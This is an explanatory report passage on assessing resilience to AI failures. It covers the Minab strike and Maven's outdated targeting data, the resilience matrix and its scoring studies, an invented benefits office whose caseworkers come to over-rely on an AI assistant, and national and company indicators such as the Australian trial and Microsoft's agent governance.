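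Somewhat more evidence supports a shortage of time as an explanation, because the number of strikes is public. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that military operators have extremely little time to review the intelligence and confirm that targets are legitimate. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, distinguished targets found during combat from those planned beforehand. She argued that the United States had time to plan because it chose when to start the war and was not responding to an attack. The planners wanted to move quickly to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. That may justify striking many targets at once, but it doesn't explain why staff could not have checked a fixed site weeks earlier.

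Haste and false assumptions also kill civilians without AI. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. In 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. In his view, AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up that kind of error. If so, Maven may have contributed to the Minab strike mainly by letting an old mistake pass through the process faster.

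### Warnings and the chain of approval

O'Connor summarises the press reports as describing "ignored warnings", but the Los Angeles Times account suggests something slightly different. If the analyst's 2019 note sat in an unconnected system, the people who approved the strike may never have seen it. That would be a failure of organisation rather than judgement, since more careful reviewers would not have found the note in the file in front of them.

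A target normally goes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Maven now sits between the first inputs and the later reviews. Multiple reviews offer little protection when they all depend on one database. Suppose five reviewers would each notice a wrong label half the time. All five would miss it only about 3% of the time if they worked from separate evidence, but every time if they all read the same record and nothing in it hinted at the error.

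Civilian-harm teams, whose checks include mapping a target's civilian surroundings and assessing who is likely to be there, could have supplied separate evidence. Hegseth had cut these teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people across the Pentagon, and Centcom's team shrank from ten to one, according to people with direct knowledge. The officials said that no team member reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve the group in planning. Such a review was routine but not mandatory, and it is uncertain whether it would have raised doubts about the school. A Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment. Hegseth has defended US targeting procedures in general terms, insisting that the United States never targets civilians, but a military that never targets civilians could still strike a school if it was mistaken about what the building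 was.

### What a test of the model could have found

If the reports are right, a test of the model could have revealed at most one of the main failures.

| Reported failure | Could a test of the model find it? | What else could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Military label years out of date | Not if the model sees only the label | Comparing records with recent images |
| Analyst's note in an unconnected system | No | Following a correction to see whether it reaches the database |
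| No alert about stale or conflicting information | Yes, if the test includes such conflicts | Trials of the whole platform |
| Staff expected an alert | No | Asking staff what they think the software checks |
| Too little time for review | No | An exercise at wartime pace |
| No civilian-harm review | No | An audit of the approval procedure |

Evaluators could test for missing alerts by giving the system a file that labels a site as a barracks, along with a recent image of a playground there, and counting how often it flags the conflict. A poor result would be a reason to improve the software or warn its users. But the test assumes that the system receives the conflicting evidence in use. If Maven received only the old label, even a model with perfect reasoning would have repeated it, and would have done well in any evaluation that treated the label as correct. The published accounts do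 not establish whether Maven's inputs included recent images of the school.

An exercise with real staff could reveal some of the other failures. The organisers might hide 20 outdated sites in a list of 1,000 and count how many the reviewers remove at wartime pace. They could then repeat the exercise with more time, or tell the staff that the software does not check the age of its data. Comparing the results would help to separate the effects of haste and misplaced trust in the software. As in other field tests, the reviewers would probably do better than they would under real pressure.

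The argument for assessing more than the model does not depend on the disputed claim of over-reliance. Even if every reviewer had understood Maven's limits perfectly, the outdated label, the stranded note and the missing civilian-harm review would have remained, and all three lie outside the model. It is unclear whether a wider assessment would have prevented the strike. After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon built up teams to look for this danger, but it later dismantled most of them.

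### Why one strike cannot give a rate

The Minab strike became known because it killed so many children and left damage that satellites could photograph. A similar error that destroyed an empty warehouse might never have been discovered. Dividing one known mistake by the 13,000 targets of the first month would therefore give an error rate too low to be meaningful, and treating Minab as typical would give one far too high.

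An estimate would need a random sample of strikes and a check of what was actually at each site. If investigators examined 200 strikes and found two with the same kind of error, the best estimate for the month would be about 130 such errors, with a wide margin of error. To find out whether Maven made these errors more or less common, they would also need a comparable sample from operations without it. The causes of the Minab strike are disputed, so it cannot be confidently counted as a case of over-reliance. Lewis considers the lack of follow-up a greater risk than the choice between human and machine decisions, because a military that does not assess the effects of its AI-assisted operations cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

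## The resilience matrix

The failures officials described after Minab were in the data, in what staff expected of the software, and in how the military organised its reviews. Investigators can sort failures this way afterwards, but planners need to find the gaps beforehand, and the resilience matrix is a table designed for this. Its rows are the physical, information, cognitive and social domains, and its columns are four stages of a disruption: prepare, absorb, recover and adapt.

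### Origins

The rows come from David Alberts's work in the early 2000s on networked military operations. The columns are the four abilities that make up resilience in a 2012 US National Academies report on disasters. Igor Linkov, a scientist at the US Army Corps of Engineers, and his colleagues combined the two in 2013, in one article on resilience policy and another on cyber security.

The resilience matrix is intended as an alternative to conventional risk assessment, which multiplies the threat by the system's vulnerability and the consequences. Collier and colleagues explain that this calculation is difficult in cyber security because attackers adapt and nobody can list every form an attack might take. Linkov and Kott (2018), in *Fundamental Concepts of Cyber Resilience*, write that resilience assessment starts by assuming that something has already damaged the system. They also separate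 resilience from robustness. If the same shock hits two systems, the more robust one loses less performance, and the more resilient one regains more of what it lost in a given time.

### What each cell asks

Each of the 16 cells covers how a system carries out one of the four abilities in one of the four domains. In the original cyber security version, for example, the cell for "cognitive" and "recover" covers how people's decisions help the system recover from an attack. An entry in that cell might be a procedure for choosing which service to restore first.

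The cyber security version has 49 measures in all. This table gives one for each cell, adapted from the selection in Collier and colleagues.

| | Prepare | Absorb | Recover | Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical** | Put controls and sensors on critical equipment | Use spare equipment to continue the service | Repair faulty controls and sensors | Review how equipment is set up |
| **Information** | Plan how to store and contain sensitive data | Send relevant data to decision makers | Compare systems before and after the event | Record how long discovery and recovery took |
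| **Cognitive** | Understand trade-offs between the organisation's goals | Concentrate on critical services | Set procedures for choosing recovery options | Review how managers made decisions |
| **Social** | Build a culture of cyber awareness | Contact experts and responsible staff | Determine the organisation's liability | Evaluate how employees responded |

Most of the entries in the table are actions to take rather than quantities to measure, so the table gives no objective way to compare systems, as Ligo, Kott and Linkov (2021) concede in *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent*. The cognitive row is mostly about planning and managers' decisions around an attack. None of its measures covers whether staff would notice a wrong answer from a machine, so using the matrix to assess over-reliance requires new measures.

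### Scoring the Rockaway Peninsula

*A matrix approach to community resilience assessment* (Fox-Lent, Bates and Linkov, 2015) turned the table into a scoring method and tried it on the Rockaway Peninsula, a strip of land in Queens, New York, with 115,000 residents. In 2012, Hurricane Sandy washed away almost all of the peninsula's beaches and destroyed its boardwalk.

Assessors first define the system and the threats. They then choose three to five critical functions, meaning services that must continue through the event. They score all 16 cells for each function and then combine the tables. For Rockaway, the researchers considered coastal storms and only one function, housing.

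Scores run from 0 to 1. For each cell, the assessors choose a measure, decide which value would be poor and which would be good enough, and see where the actual value falls between them:

score = (actual value − poor value) ÷ (good value − poor value)

Rebuilding the beaches and dunes after Sandy took 10 months. The researchers set the good value at 2 months, the time it takes to put new sand in place, and the poor value at 12 months, when the next hurricane season would arrive. The score was therefore (10 − 12) ÷ (2 − 12) = 0.2. Where they had no suitable number, they used a rating of high, medium or low, scored as 1, 0.5 or 0.

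The table shows the published scores, with simple averages added in the last row.

| | Prepare | Absorb | Recover | Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical** | 0.47 (length and height of dunes) | 0.75 (coast protected from erosion) | 0.20 (time to rebuild beaches) | 0.50 (adaptability of sea defences) |
| **Information** | 1.00 (weather forecasts) | 0.07 (users of the city's alert system) | 0.50 (guidance on rebuilding) | 0.08 (attendance at planning meetings) |
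| **Cognitive** | 0.64 (severity of storm planned for) | 1.00 (shelter places for evacuees) | 0.15 (rebuilding money paid out in a year) | 0.10 (years to plan and build new defences) |
| **Social** | 0.50 (education about storms) | 0.68 (residents likely to evacuate) | 0.60 (residents still displaced after a year) | 0.34 (median household income) |
| **Average** | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Rockaway scored higher on preparing for storms and absorbing them than on recovering and adapting. Fox-Lent and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to slowness, not to a lack of resources. They add that money arrives soon after a storm, but a community in disarray spends it on restoring what was there before.

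Some of the scores depend heavily on the chosen limits. For example, the city could shelter 20% of the people it evacuated, and the researchers set 20% as the good value, so the cell scored a perfect 1. That limit may be reasonable, since many evacuees stay with friends or relatives. But if the good value were 100%, the cell would score 0.2 and the average for "absorb" would fall from 0.63 to about 0.43.

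The cognitive row has a more basic problem. Shelter places and rebuilding money result from past decisions and reveal little about how well people judge a situation. The researchers suggest using checklists in this domain because assessors can count plans even when they cannot tell whether the plans are good enough. That would be a serious weakness in assessing over-reliance, because an office could score well by counting its AI training courses even if the staff who took them never caught an error.

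In the Rockaway study, the researchers chose the measures themselves from reports and interviews, although they recommend using a panel of local experts and residents. In Mobile, Alabama, they did draw on a regional workshop (Fox-Lent, Bates and Linkov, 2015, *Matrix Approach to Coastal Community Resilience Assessment*). The Rockaway study shows that people can fill in the table with existing data. It doesn't show that places with higher scores recover better, and several scores describe what happened after Sandy, so they aren't predictions of it.

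### The Savannah workshops

A decade later, for *Streamlined Assessments are Integral to Operationalizing Resilience* (2025), Watson, Deegan and colleagues worked with the Army Corps of Engineers' Savannah District, which runs three large dams, and held two workshops with emergency managers, engineers and other staff. The participants regarded earlier, more detailed assessments as "one-and-done" because they took so much work that nobody repeated them. As a result, the assessments could not show whether a new project had helped.

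The researchers asked participants to place the district's capabilities in the matrix. Many, such as back-up systems and emergency staffing, belonged to the "absorb" stage, and participants identified fewer measurable capabilities for recovering and adapting. This agrees with the Rockaway scores, but the two studies are not independent, because Linkov worked on both and both dealt largely with flooding.

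The table's design may explain part of the imbalance. It had no column for "prepare", so hazard forecasting ended up under "absorb". It also omitted the cognitive domain, so an operator's decision about when to open a spillway gate had no row of its own. Watson and colleagues do not explain this omission. They may have wanted to reuse data the district already collected, and such records seldom describe people's judgement.

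The omission may be part of a wider pattern. *Science and Practice of Resilience Quantification* (Linkov, July 2026) presents a Corps screening tool for watersheds that also lists only the physical, information and social domains, although Linkov's general matrix still has all four. A version without the cognitive row is easier to complete, but an assessor looking for over-reliance would lose the most relevant part of the table.

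### An illustration: a benefits office

In this invented example, caseworkers in a public benefits office use an AI assistant that reads each claim and drafts a decision, which they can accept or change. After a software update, the assistant counts some claimants' savings twice and drafts refusals for people who qualify. The office's critical function is to pay the right people the right amount on time. Each cell of the table lists what the office could check.

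| | Prepare | Absorb | Recover | Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical** | Is there a way to process claims without the assistant? | Can the office switch to it the same day? | Can the supplier restore the earlier version? | Has the office fixed whatever slowed the switch? |
| **Information** | Does each file record which version drafted the decision? | Can staff pick out all drafts that involve savings? | Can they find every claim wrongly refused? | Do tests of the next update include these claims? |
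| **Cognitive** | How many deliberately planted errors do caseworkers catch? | Do they notice the wrong refusals and work out the right answer? | Can they decide reopened claims without the old draft? | Do they catch more errors after retraining? |
| **Social** | Who has the authority to suspend the assistant? | Does that person act, and tell claimants? | Does the office pay what it owes without waiting for appeals? | Have managers changed targets that left no time for checking? |

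A model evaluation could find the double counting before the update if the supplier tested the assistant on old claims with known answers. It would not show whether the caseworkers notice the error or whether the office can trace the people it refused. An assessment that ends at release can easily miss these questions because they concern what happens after something goes wrong.

The table also helps establish who has to act. Only the supplier can restore the earlier version, and only the office can change its targets. Fox-Lent and colleagues drew up a similar list of responsible agencies for Rockaway, where much of the floodwater came from the bay side of the peninsula. The Corps could build stronger defences on the Atlantic side, but the bay side was outside its authority, so its work would have had limited effect without a partner.

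### Averages and weights

Suppose the office scores 0.9 in the physical domain, 0.9 in information, 0.1 in cognitive and 0.7 in social. The cognitive score is 0.1 because the caseworkers corrected only 10 of the 100 wrong drafts that managers planted. The average still looks respectable, at (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.7) ÷ 4 = 0.65. A second office with 0.65 in every domain would have the same average, but its caseworkers would correct 65 of the 100 drafts.

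Multiplying scores makes a very low one harder to hide. *Operationalizing vulnerability and resilience interdependencies in drought risk management* uses multiplication for this reason, noting that sums can be misleadingly high when one component is strong and another is close to zero. If the office multiplies its four scores and takes the fourth root, it gets 0.49, while the second office still gets 0.65. The lower figure signals a problem but doesn't identify it, so the office also has to report its lowest score.

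Giving the cognitive domain more weight helps less than one might expect, because the first office's average would not fall below 0.5 until that domain had about 45% of the total weight.

The developers of the matrix partly accept this objection. Fox-Lent and colleagues warn against assuming that strength in one domain or stage makes up for weakness in another, and they display all 16 cells in five colours because exact figures would suggest too much precision. But they also let assessors combine the cells into an overall picture, and Watson and colleagues use weights to produce a simplified score. A manager who sees only the final score could easily miss the cognitive failure.

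Fox-Lent and colleagues leave the choice of weights to the agency or stakeholder group that carries out the assessment, and keep the raw data for neutral parties to use. For a fuller study of Rockaway, they suggested weights that reflect the Corps's mission: 40% for housing, 30% for wildlife habitat, 20% for water transport and 10% for recreation. Residents might well choose differently. Linkov and Kott acknowledge that the difficulty of expressing people's values formally has held back methods of this kind, and hope that decision analysis will help.

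This is a reasonable answer if the people affected have a say. In the benefits office, managers might give most weight to speed, while claimants would probably care more about accuracy. Local measures also make the matrix less useful to a regulator comparing 50 offices, because each office could choose limits that make it look good. Fox-Lent and colleagues accept that there was no clear way to validate such measures from outside. They conclude that only the community concerned can judge whether an assessment is useful, but an office that relies too heavily on its assistant may be a poor judge of that.

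### Links between the cells

Scoring the cells separately also ignores how they affect one another. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the matrix does not model the system, and describe a network simulation that does. In the simulation, a system could have spare connections and could get better at switching to them. Improving both made the system much more resilient, but improving only one soon stopped helping. Similarly, spare caseworkers would help the benefits office during a breakdown only if they could take over quickly and decide claims unaided.

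Losses can also spread from one part of a system to another. When the Key Bridge in Baltimore collapsed, its debris blocked access to the port. According to an estimate in Linkov's slides, the bridge closure alone would have reduced economic output by $234 million, but the bridge and port closures together reduced it by $1.561 billion, so an assessment of only the bridge would have missed most of the loss.

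An improvement in one cell can make another worse. Fox-Lent and colleagues give the example of mobile pumps, which help residents recover from a flood but discharge untreated water into the environment. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a review of research on people working with AI, describes a similar problem with explanations, which can make an AI system's advice more transparent but, when long, can overload users and reinforce automation bias. If the benefits office added a page of reasoning to every draft, its information score might rise while its cognitive score fell.

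Fox-Lent and colleagues answer that tracing every connection in a community would usually take too much time and money. They recommend improving all parts of the system, so that an unknown link is less likely to lead to a weak point. They also recommend rescoring the cells for each proposed project to record losses as well as gains. They intended the matrix as the first of three tiers of assessment, with modelling to follow. *Resilience Matrix for Comprehensive Urban Resilience Planning* (2018) likewise presents it as a screening tool for finding areas to investigate further.

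That answers the objection as long as the further investigation happens. If the benefits office stops at the matrix, it has a list of weak points but no estimate of how many people it will wrongly refuse. Advice to improve everything is also little help to an office that can afford only one or two changes.

### Sudden shock and slow erosion

The columns of the matrix follow an event from preparation to aftermath, and "recover" implies a normal state to return to. Related methods share this assumption and plot a system's performance over time as a curve that drops when a disruption begins and rises as the system recovers. Collier and colleagues describe a version in which resilience is the area under the curve, on a scale from 0 to 1. According to *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (2026), analysts have traditionally had to know when the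 event began and ended, or mark the stages by hand.

This approach works well for a breakdown of the assistant, because everyone notices when the trouble starts and when it ends. If the assistant fails for two days out of ten, and the office issues only a quarter of its usual decisions on those days, the area is (8 + 2 × 0.25) ÷ 10 = 0.85.

Over-reliance can grow without any such event. Suppose the assistant drafts 1,000 decisions a week and 50 of them are wrong. At first, the caseworkers catch and correct 60% of the errors, so 20 wrong decisions go out each week. As they get used to the assistant, the share they catch falls by two percentage points a month. The number of wrong decisions going out each week therefore rises by one a month, which nobody is likely to notice. After two years, the caseworkers catch only 12% of the errors and 44 wrong decisions go out each week. By then the office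 has issued about 1,300 more wrong decisions than it would have if the caseworkers had kept catching 60% of the errors.

This would barely show on the curve. If the office tracks how many decisions it issues, performance never drops and the area is a perfect 1. Even the share of correct decisions falls only from 98% to 95.6%. The share of errors caught is a much better indicator, but ordinary records do not contain it because unnoticed errors go unrecorded. To measure it, the office has to plant errors or recheck a sample of decisions.

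Good recovery from one breakdown offers little reassurance about other kinds of failure. *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024) points out that conclusions from a single performance curve apply only to the event and situation it records. For example, an office might restore a failed AI assistant within an hour but still accept incorrect drafts from it for years.

Linkov recognises part of the problem. In a 2026 slide headed "Traditional resilience model fails against chronic disruption", he uses repeated hurricanes in New Orleans and weekly deaths from COVID-19 to show that events may have no clear phases and that full recovery is not guaranteed. Those disruptions were visible, so a closer match is the gradual threat described in *Resilience Strategies and Approaches to Contain Systemic Threats*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Drawing on guidelines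 for systemic risk, Linkov, Trump and Hynes (2019) note there that such threats can be almost imperceptible at first, although that is the best time to deal with them.

Another difficulty is that a bad state can be stable. *Resilience* (2026) argues that a system whose performance never settles can still count as resilient if it continues to function. By that standard, the benefits office would count as resilient even if it wrongly refused people every week. The OECD paper is more careful. It treats the oxygen-starved "dead zones" in the Pacific as resilient because they tend to stay as they are, although hardly any sea life survives there. Over-reliance could persist for similar reasons. Once managers cut staff because the assistant saves time, the remaining caseworkers no longer have time to check its drafts.

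Research on ageing offers one way to deal with a moving baseline. *System models for resilience in gerontology* (Klasa, Galaitsi and colleagues, 2021) adapts the matrix for older adults, whose abilities decline even without a crisis. It measures resilience against that decline and suggests thresholds for deciding when to intervene. An office could adopt the thresholds, but it should be wary of treating decline as normal, because managers can do something about careless checking, while physical ageing is inevitable.

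Linkov, Trump and Hynes advise assessors to define success and failure in advance and to update the matrix regularly. The benefits office could measure the share of planted errors its caseworkers catch in the first month, which is 60% in the example, and decide then that anything below 40% counts as a disruption, even if nothing has visibly gone wrong. The caseworkers' catch rate would fall to 40% after ten months.

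Each new result should be compared with the first month's result as well as the previous one. With 50 planted errors per quarter, chance would typically shift the difference between two results by about ten percentage points, which is more than the real quarterly decline of six points. Over two years the decline is 48 points, which chance could not plausibly explain.

Slow erosion also makes a sudden shock worse. If the assistant breaks down after two years, the office may depend on caseworkers who have rarely decided a claim alone, much like Bainbridge's plant operators. An assessment done in the month of installation would still give them a good score for absorbing a breakdown. The participants in Savannah wanted an assessment simple enough to repeat, and for over-reliance, repeatability matters at least as much as detail.

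### Applications to AI

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an application of the full matrix to AI assistants. Ligo and colleagues consider a related use, assessing autonomous programs that defend computer networks. They observe that these programs produce logs and other numerical data, which a purely qualitative assessment would leave unused. But they focus on whether a network withstands an attack, not whether people accept bad advice.

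The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a table with similar columns, labelled resist, absorb, recover and adapt. Its rows are risks, such as biological attacks, cyberattacks and manipulation, rather than domains. The table is useful for planning how society might respond to each danger, but it does not separately cover the judgement of the people using an AI system. It also defines resistance and absorption in terms of a shock.

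Ahmed and colleagues pay more attention to gradual change. They divide work with AI into task allocation, interaction, feedback and long-term adoption, and describe how problems at one stage can lead to others later. For example, an unclear division of labour can make people complacent, and prolonged use can erode their skills. These stages fit the benefits office's slow decline better than the stages of a disaster do. However, Ahmed and colleagues built their framework from earlier research and have not yet tested it, and it has no scores.

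A trial of the matrix in real offices would not be hard to design. Two teams could score the same office separately to show how much the result depends on the assessors. Researchers could then follow several offices for a year or two to see whether those with low cognitive scores issued more wrong decisions.

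## Indicators of a country's or a company's resilience to AI

The resilience matrix suits a single organisation or place, but a developer may release a model in dozens of countries at once. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposed a set of national indicators to inform release decisions and narrow the context gap. If a country had weak defences against hacking, for example, the developer could test the model's hacking abilities more thoroughly or make it refuse more requests. A government could use the same indicators to decide what to strengthen first.

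### Three capacities

The framework has three parts. Vulnerability covers the background conditions that make a society more susceptible to harm. Coping capacity covers the resources that help it absorb a shock, respond and recover in the immediate aftermath. Adaptive capacity covers policies and other measures that make harm less likely or less severe over the medium to long term. These include lasting changes to whole systems, such as using AI to find and fix software flaws across a government.

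Nobody can measure resilience to AI directly, so assessors use proxies. They first choose a risk, because a country may be ready for hackers but not for an epidemic. Then they identify what would affect the outcome and find a figure to represent it. For instance, a population in poor health would suffer more in a biological attack, and infant mortality is a rough guide to a population's health. The figures can come from published statistics or from questionnaires completed by officials or outside experts.

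This table gives some of the proposed indicators.

| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Vulnerability** | Share of people online; share of businesses that have had cyber incidents | Hospital beds per person; infant mortality; activity of terrorist groups |
| **Coping capacity** | Number of cybersecurity professionals; how widely organisations install security patches | Stockpiles of medicines; training for emergency staff |
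| **Adaptive capacity** | Supply of future cybersecurity staff; security standards for critical infrastructure; AI literacy | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA; long-term planning for health emergencies |

The boundary between vulnerability and coping capacity is unclear. Hospital beds count towards vulnerability and emergency services towards coping capacity, although victims of a chemical attack would need both. Gandhi and colleagues considered separating the two more clearly by defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society did not respond at all, but they decided this definition would be too difficult to apply.

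### The Australian trial

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia because they knew its AI policy and expected the data to be public. They used government publications, academic studies and international indices. For health, they relied heavily on the 2021 Global Health Security Index, which rates countries' readiness for epidemics. They found no cybersecurity index with similarly useful detail, and up-to-date figures were often hard to find.

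The table shows a selection of their results. The percentages for medical supply chains and research oversight are scores on the health index.

| Indicator | Australia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital beds per 1,000 people | 2.5 | OECD average 4.6 |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 live births | 3.2 | OECD average 4.0 |
| Businesses with 10 or more employees that had cyberattacks | 30.5% | OECD average 19.5% |
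| Developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code | 1.8 million | 19th in the world |
| Medical supply chains, including stockpiles | 61.1% | 15th in the world |
| Oversight of research that could be misused | 50% | 2nd in the world |
| Government bodies that met required cybersecurity practices | 15% | None given |

The researchers concluded from the full set of data that Australia might benefit from larger medical stockpiles, better government cybersecurity and more skilled cybersecurity staff. They also recommended training for chemical and biological incidents, which only two of six Queensland hospitals in one survey had held in the previous year. Another recommendation was to screen purchases that could contribute to an attack. Australia did not require sellers to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

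Several of the figures are weak evidence. The number of GitHub developers is a poor proxy for the number of cybersecurity professionals, because most programmers do not work in security and a raw count favours countries with large populations. The high share of businesses with cyberattacks could mean that Australia suffers more attacks or that its businesses are better at detecting them. The bed figures come from two sources, which may count beds differently. One entry lists a grade of B- for Australia's emergency plan against a NATO standard, credited to "CLAUDE", presumably Anthropic's model, with no description of the criteria.

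Gandhi and colleagues gave Australia no overall score or label, such as "high readiness". They regarded the trial as exploratory and had no baseline. They had not defined adequate resilience or collected the same data for other countries. Nobody can tell from the number alone whether 61.1% is enough for medical supply chains.

Many of the sources were rankings, which compare countries but do not set a standard, so a country can rank near the top and still be unprepared if most countries are badly prepared. Australia ranked second in the world for research oversight, although it scored only 50% and had no rule on DNA screening. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, put Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, although 85% of Australian government bodies fell short of required practices.

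### What carries over from disaster planning

The framework draws on research into disasters and development. Studies of natural hazards had already used coping and adaptive capacity to assess communities, and its definition of vulnerability follows one from the UN's disaster risk office. The idea that resilience depends on several kinds of "capital", including skills, money and social ties, comes from development studies, though the prototype covers only some of these kinds.

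The method suits AI in one respect, because planners use it to assess resilience before a shock, when they have little evidence of how a society would respond. But disaster researchers can eventually compare their indicators with what happened in floods and earthquakes. Even they struggle to weight the indicators when past shocks are few, and the record of AI-enabled attacks is much shorter. Gandhi and colleagues accept that their choice of indicators still needs supporting evidence, and recommend the framework only as a preliminary input to a broader assessment.

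Ordinary technology failures could provide some evidence of whether resilience indicators predict how well countries cope. In July 2024, a faulty software update from the US company CrowdStrike disrupted banks, airlines and police in Australia and cost the country more than A$1 billion. The outage was global, so researchers could check whether countries with better cyber indicators recovered sooner or lost less, after allowing for how many organisations used the software. Outages differ from attacks, but many of the same people and back-up systems respond to both.

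Country-level indicators are also limited because harm can cross borders. A hacker in a well-defended country can use a model there to attack a hospital in a poorly defended one, and an epidemic can spread from either. A developer that adjusted its safeguards to each user's country could therefore leave people elsewhere exposed. Country-level assessment is more useful to a government planning its own defences. It would also suit over-reliance better, since a nurse who trusts a faulty translation usually lives in the same country as the patient who receives it.

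The choice of indicators partly reflects values, as do the weights in the resilience matrix, and Gandhi and colleagues want the affected communities to help choose the indicators.

### Companies that deploy AI agents

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) examines how a company's decisions make the society into which it releases AI more or less resilient, whereas Gandhi and colleagues measured the society itself. It focuses on AI agents, which plan and use tools to complete tasks, and on the companies that supply them to others. Such a company may not have trained the underlying model, but it decides how much an agent can do without asking and what safeguards the agent has.

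The researchers started with high-priority recommendations for managing AI agents from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. They sorted them by whether they mainly affected background vulnerability, recovery from harm or prevention. The list had little on vulnerability or lasting change, so they added two indicators, one for how widely a company deploys its agents and one for the defensive tools it provides. The final set had 16 indicators.

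They tried the indicators on Microsoft, which sells agents to businesses and governments and publishes an unusual amount about its AI governance. They searched 21 of its public documents for 306 keywords, read the matching passages and kept 142 that fitted an indicator.

| Capacity | Indicators | What the researchers found in Microsoft's documents |
|---|---|---|
| **Vulnerability** | Reach of deployment; scope of autonomy; human-like descriptions of agents; limits on use | Plans for wide adoption and growing autonomy; agents described as "digital workers"; many sensitive uses lead to internal review, not a ban |
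| **Coping** | Rapid intervention; records of behaviour; human review of high-risk decisions; correction of errors | Strong on records; no emergency-shutdown commitment; no firm promise to compensate people harmed |
| **Adaptive** | Agent identity checks; incident disclosure; rewards for finding faults; risk thresholds; capability tests; outside red teaming; defensive tools; customer controls | Strong on identity checks, tests, defensive tools and customer controls; little on incidents; no ban on deploying models in the highest risk tier |

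Coverage was strongest where Microsoft's products also served safety. Customers will pay for software that checks an agent's identity, but a promise to compensate people harmed by an agent could cost the company money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar problem across society, where individual organisations tend to invest too little in resilience because its benefits are so widely spread. A study of one company cannot establish a pattern, and Simons and colleagues propose comparing Microsoft with companies that have similar incentives.

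The number of passages found is a poor guide to what a company does. Error correction had 15 matches, one of the highest counts, but Microsoft generally used "remediation" to mean fixing security problems, not making amends to people. The researchers suggest that the density of evidence might one day show where governance fits a company's product line, but counts like this one could easily mislead.

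The results also depend on who reads the passages. Simons and colleagues concluded that the documents did not discuss rapid intervention, yet their evidence for that indicator includes a Microsoft tool that detects and stops risky actions by agents. They may have been looking for an emergency off switch, but another reader could reasonably have given Microsoft some credit. They have not yet tested how often independent readers would agree.

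Public documents cannot show what Microsoft does in practice, a limit that also applies to Saeri and colleagues' study of large companies. Simons and colleagues therefore treat a gap in these documents as missing evidence rather than proof that Microsoft lacks a safeguard, though they assume that undisclosed safeguards are less likely to exist. This assumption is plausible for a programme that pays outsiders to find faults, since outsiders have to know about it. It is less convincing for shutdown procedures, which a company might keep secret from attackers.

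Disclosures can also omit what outsiders need to interpret them. Microsoft reported that none of its "incident-level events" in 2024 resulted from AI malfunctions or problems during benign use. Without knowing what qualified as an incident, an outsider cannot tell whether the agents rarely failed or whether their failures didn't count as incidents.

Good risk management inside a company does not necessarily help society. Simons and colleagues give the example of a tobacco company that can withstand any recession. They suggest using incident databases to check whether companies that score well on particular indicators have fewer or less severe incidents with their agents.

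### The Safety Report's table of measures

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes a simpler approach and lists examples of protective measures. Its four headings match the stages of the resilience matrix, except that "resist", which means making a shock less likely or less severe before it happens, replaces "prepare". Besides the rows for particular dangers, the table has one for measures that apply to many risks:

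| Resist | Absorb | Recover | Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public education about risks and impacts; third-party audits before deployment; simulations of effects on society | Keeping a human in the loop to maintain critical functions when AI fails because of attacks, errors or unexpected behaviour | Incident response procedures to restore functions after emergencies | Insurance to redistribute risk and encourage long-term investment in safety; standards to establish new basic practices |

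The entry under "absorb" depends on a person who notices the failure and can still do the work. Bainbridge argued that automation tends to weaken both abilities.

The table lists measures to take, while Gandhi and colleagues' framework lists quantities to track, and the two classify some of the same things differently. DNA screening is under "resist" in the Safety Report but under adaptive capacity in the framework. Medical stockpiles are under "recover" in the Safety Report and coping capacity in the framework. Anyone comparing two national assessments should therefore compare individual measures before relying on totals for each heading.

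None of the examples involved AI. Because such measures are largely untested against AI risks, the Safety Report recommends a cycle of forecasting, pilot schemes and evaluation. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds "identify" before the same four headings. This is particularly relevant to over-reliance, which can continue for years without anyone recognising it as a disruption.

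### The missing indicators of over-reliance

Gandhi and colleagues started with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological attacks because both appeared in the 2025 International AI Safety Report and in developers' safety frameworks. They designed their indicators to cover what tests of the model leave out, but took the risks from the same frameworks that rely on those tests. The first version therefore omitted over-reliance, which they propose adding later, along with emotional dependence and the loss of thinking skills.

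The prototype's closest indicator of reliance is AI literacy, but the Australian results include no figure for it. In a survey cited as background to the trial, 50% of Australians reported using AI regularly or semi-regularly, compared with an average of 66% across 47 countries, but usage figures do not measure reliance.

A government could adapt the three capacities to its benefits offices. For vulnerability, it could record the share of claims that begin as an AI draft. For coping capacity, it could count the offices able to decide claims for a week without the assistant. For adaptive capacity, it could count the offices that regularly plant errors and retrain staff who miss them, but it would also need to report the share of errors caught. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that their framework describes a single point in time and suggest adding data from later years. Measuring over-reliance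 would require collecting data over time from the start.

Simons and colleagues' company indicators come somewhat closer to the problem. One is whether a company calls an agent a "digital colleague". Staff may then trust it as they would a person, and the Berkeley guidance advises against such language. Another is which decisions go to a human reviewer. Microsoft's documents mostly describe automating routine actions and leaving ambiguous cases to people, much like the arrangement Bainbridge criticised. But neither indicator measures whether the reviewer spots the agent's mistakes.

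### Competing meanings of "AI resilience"

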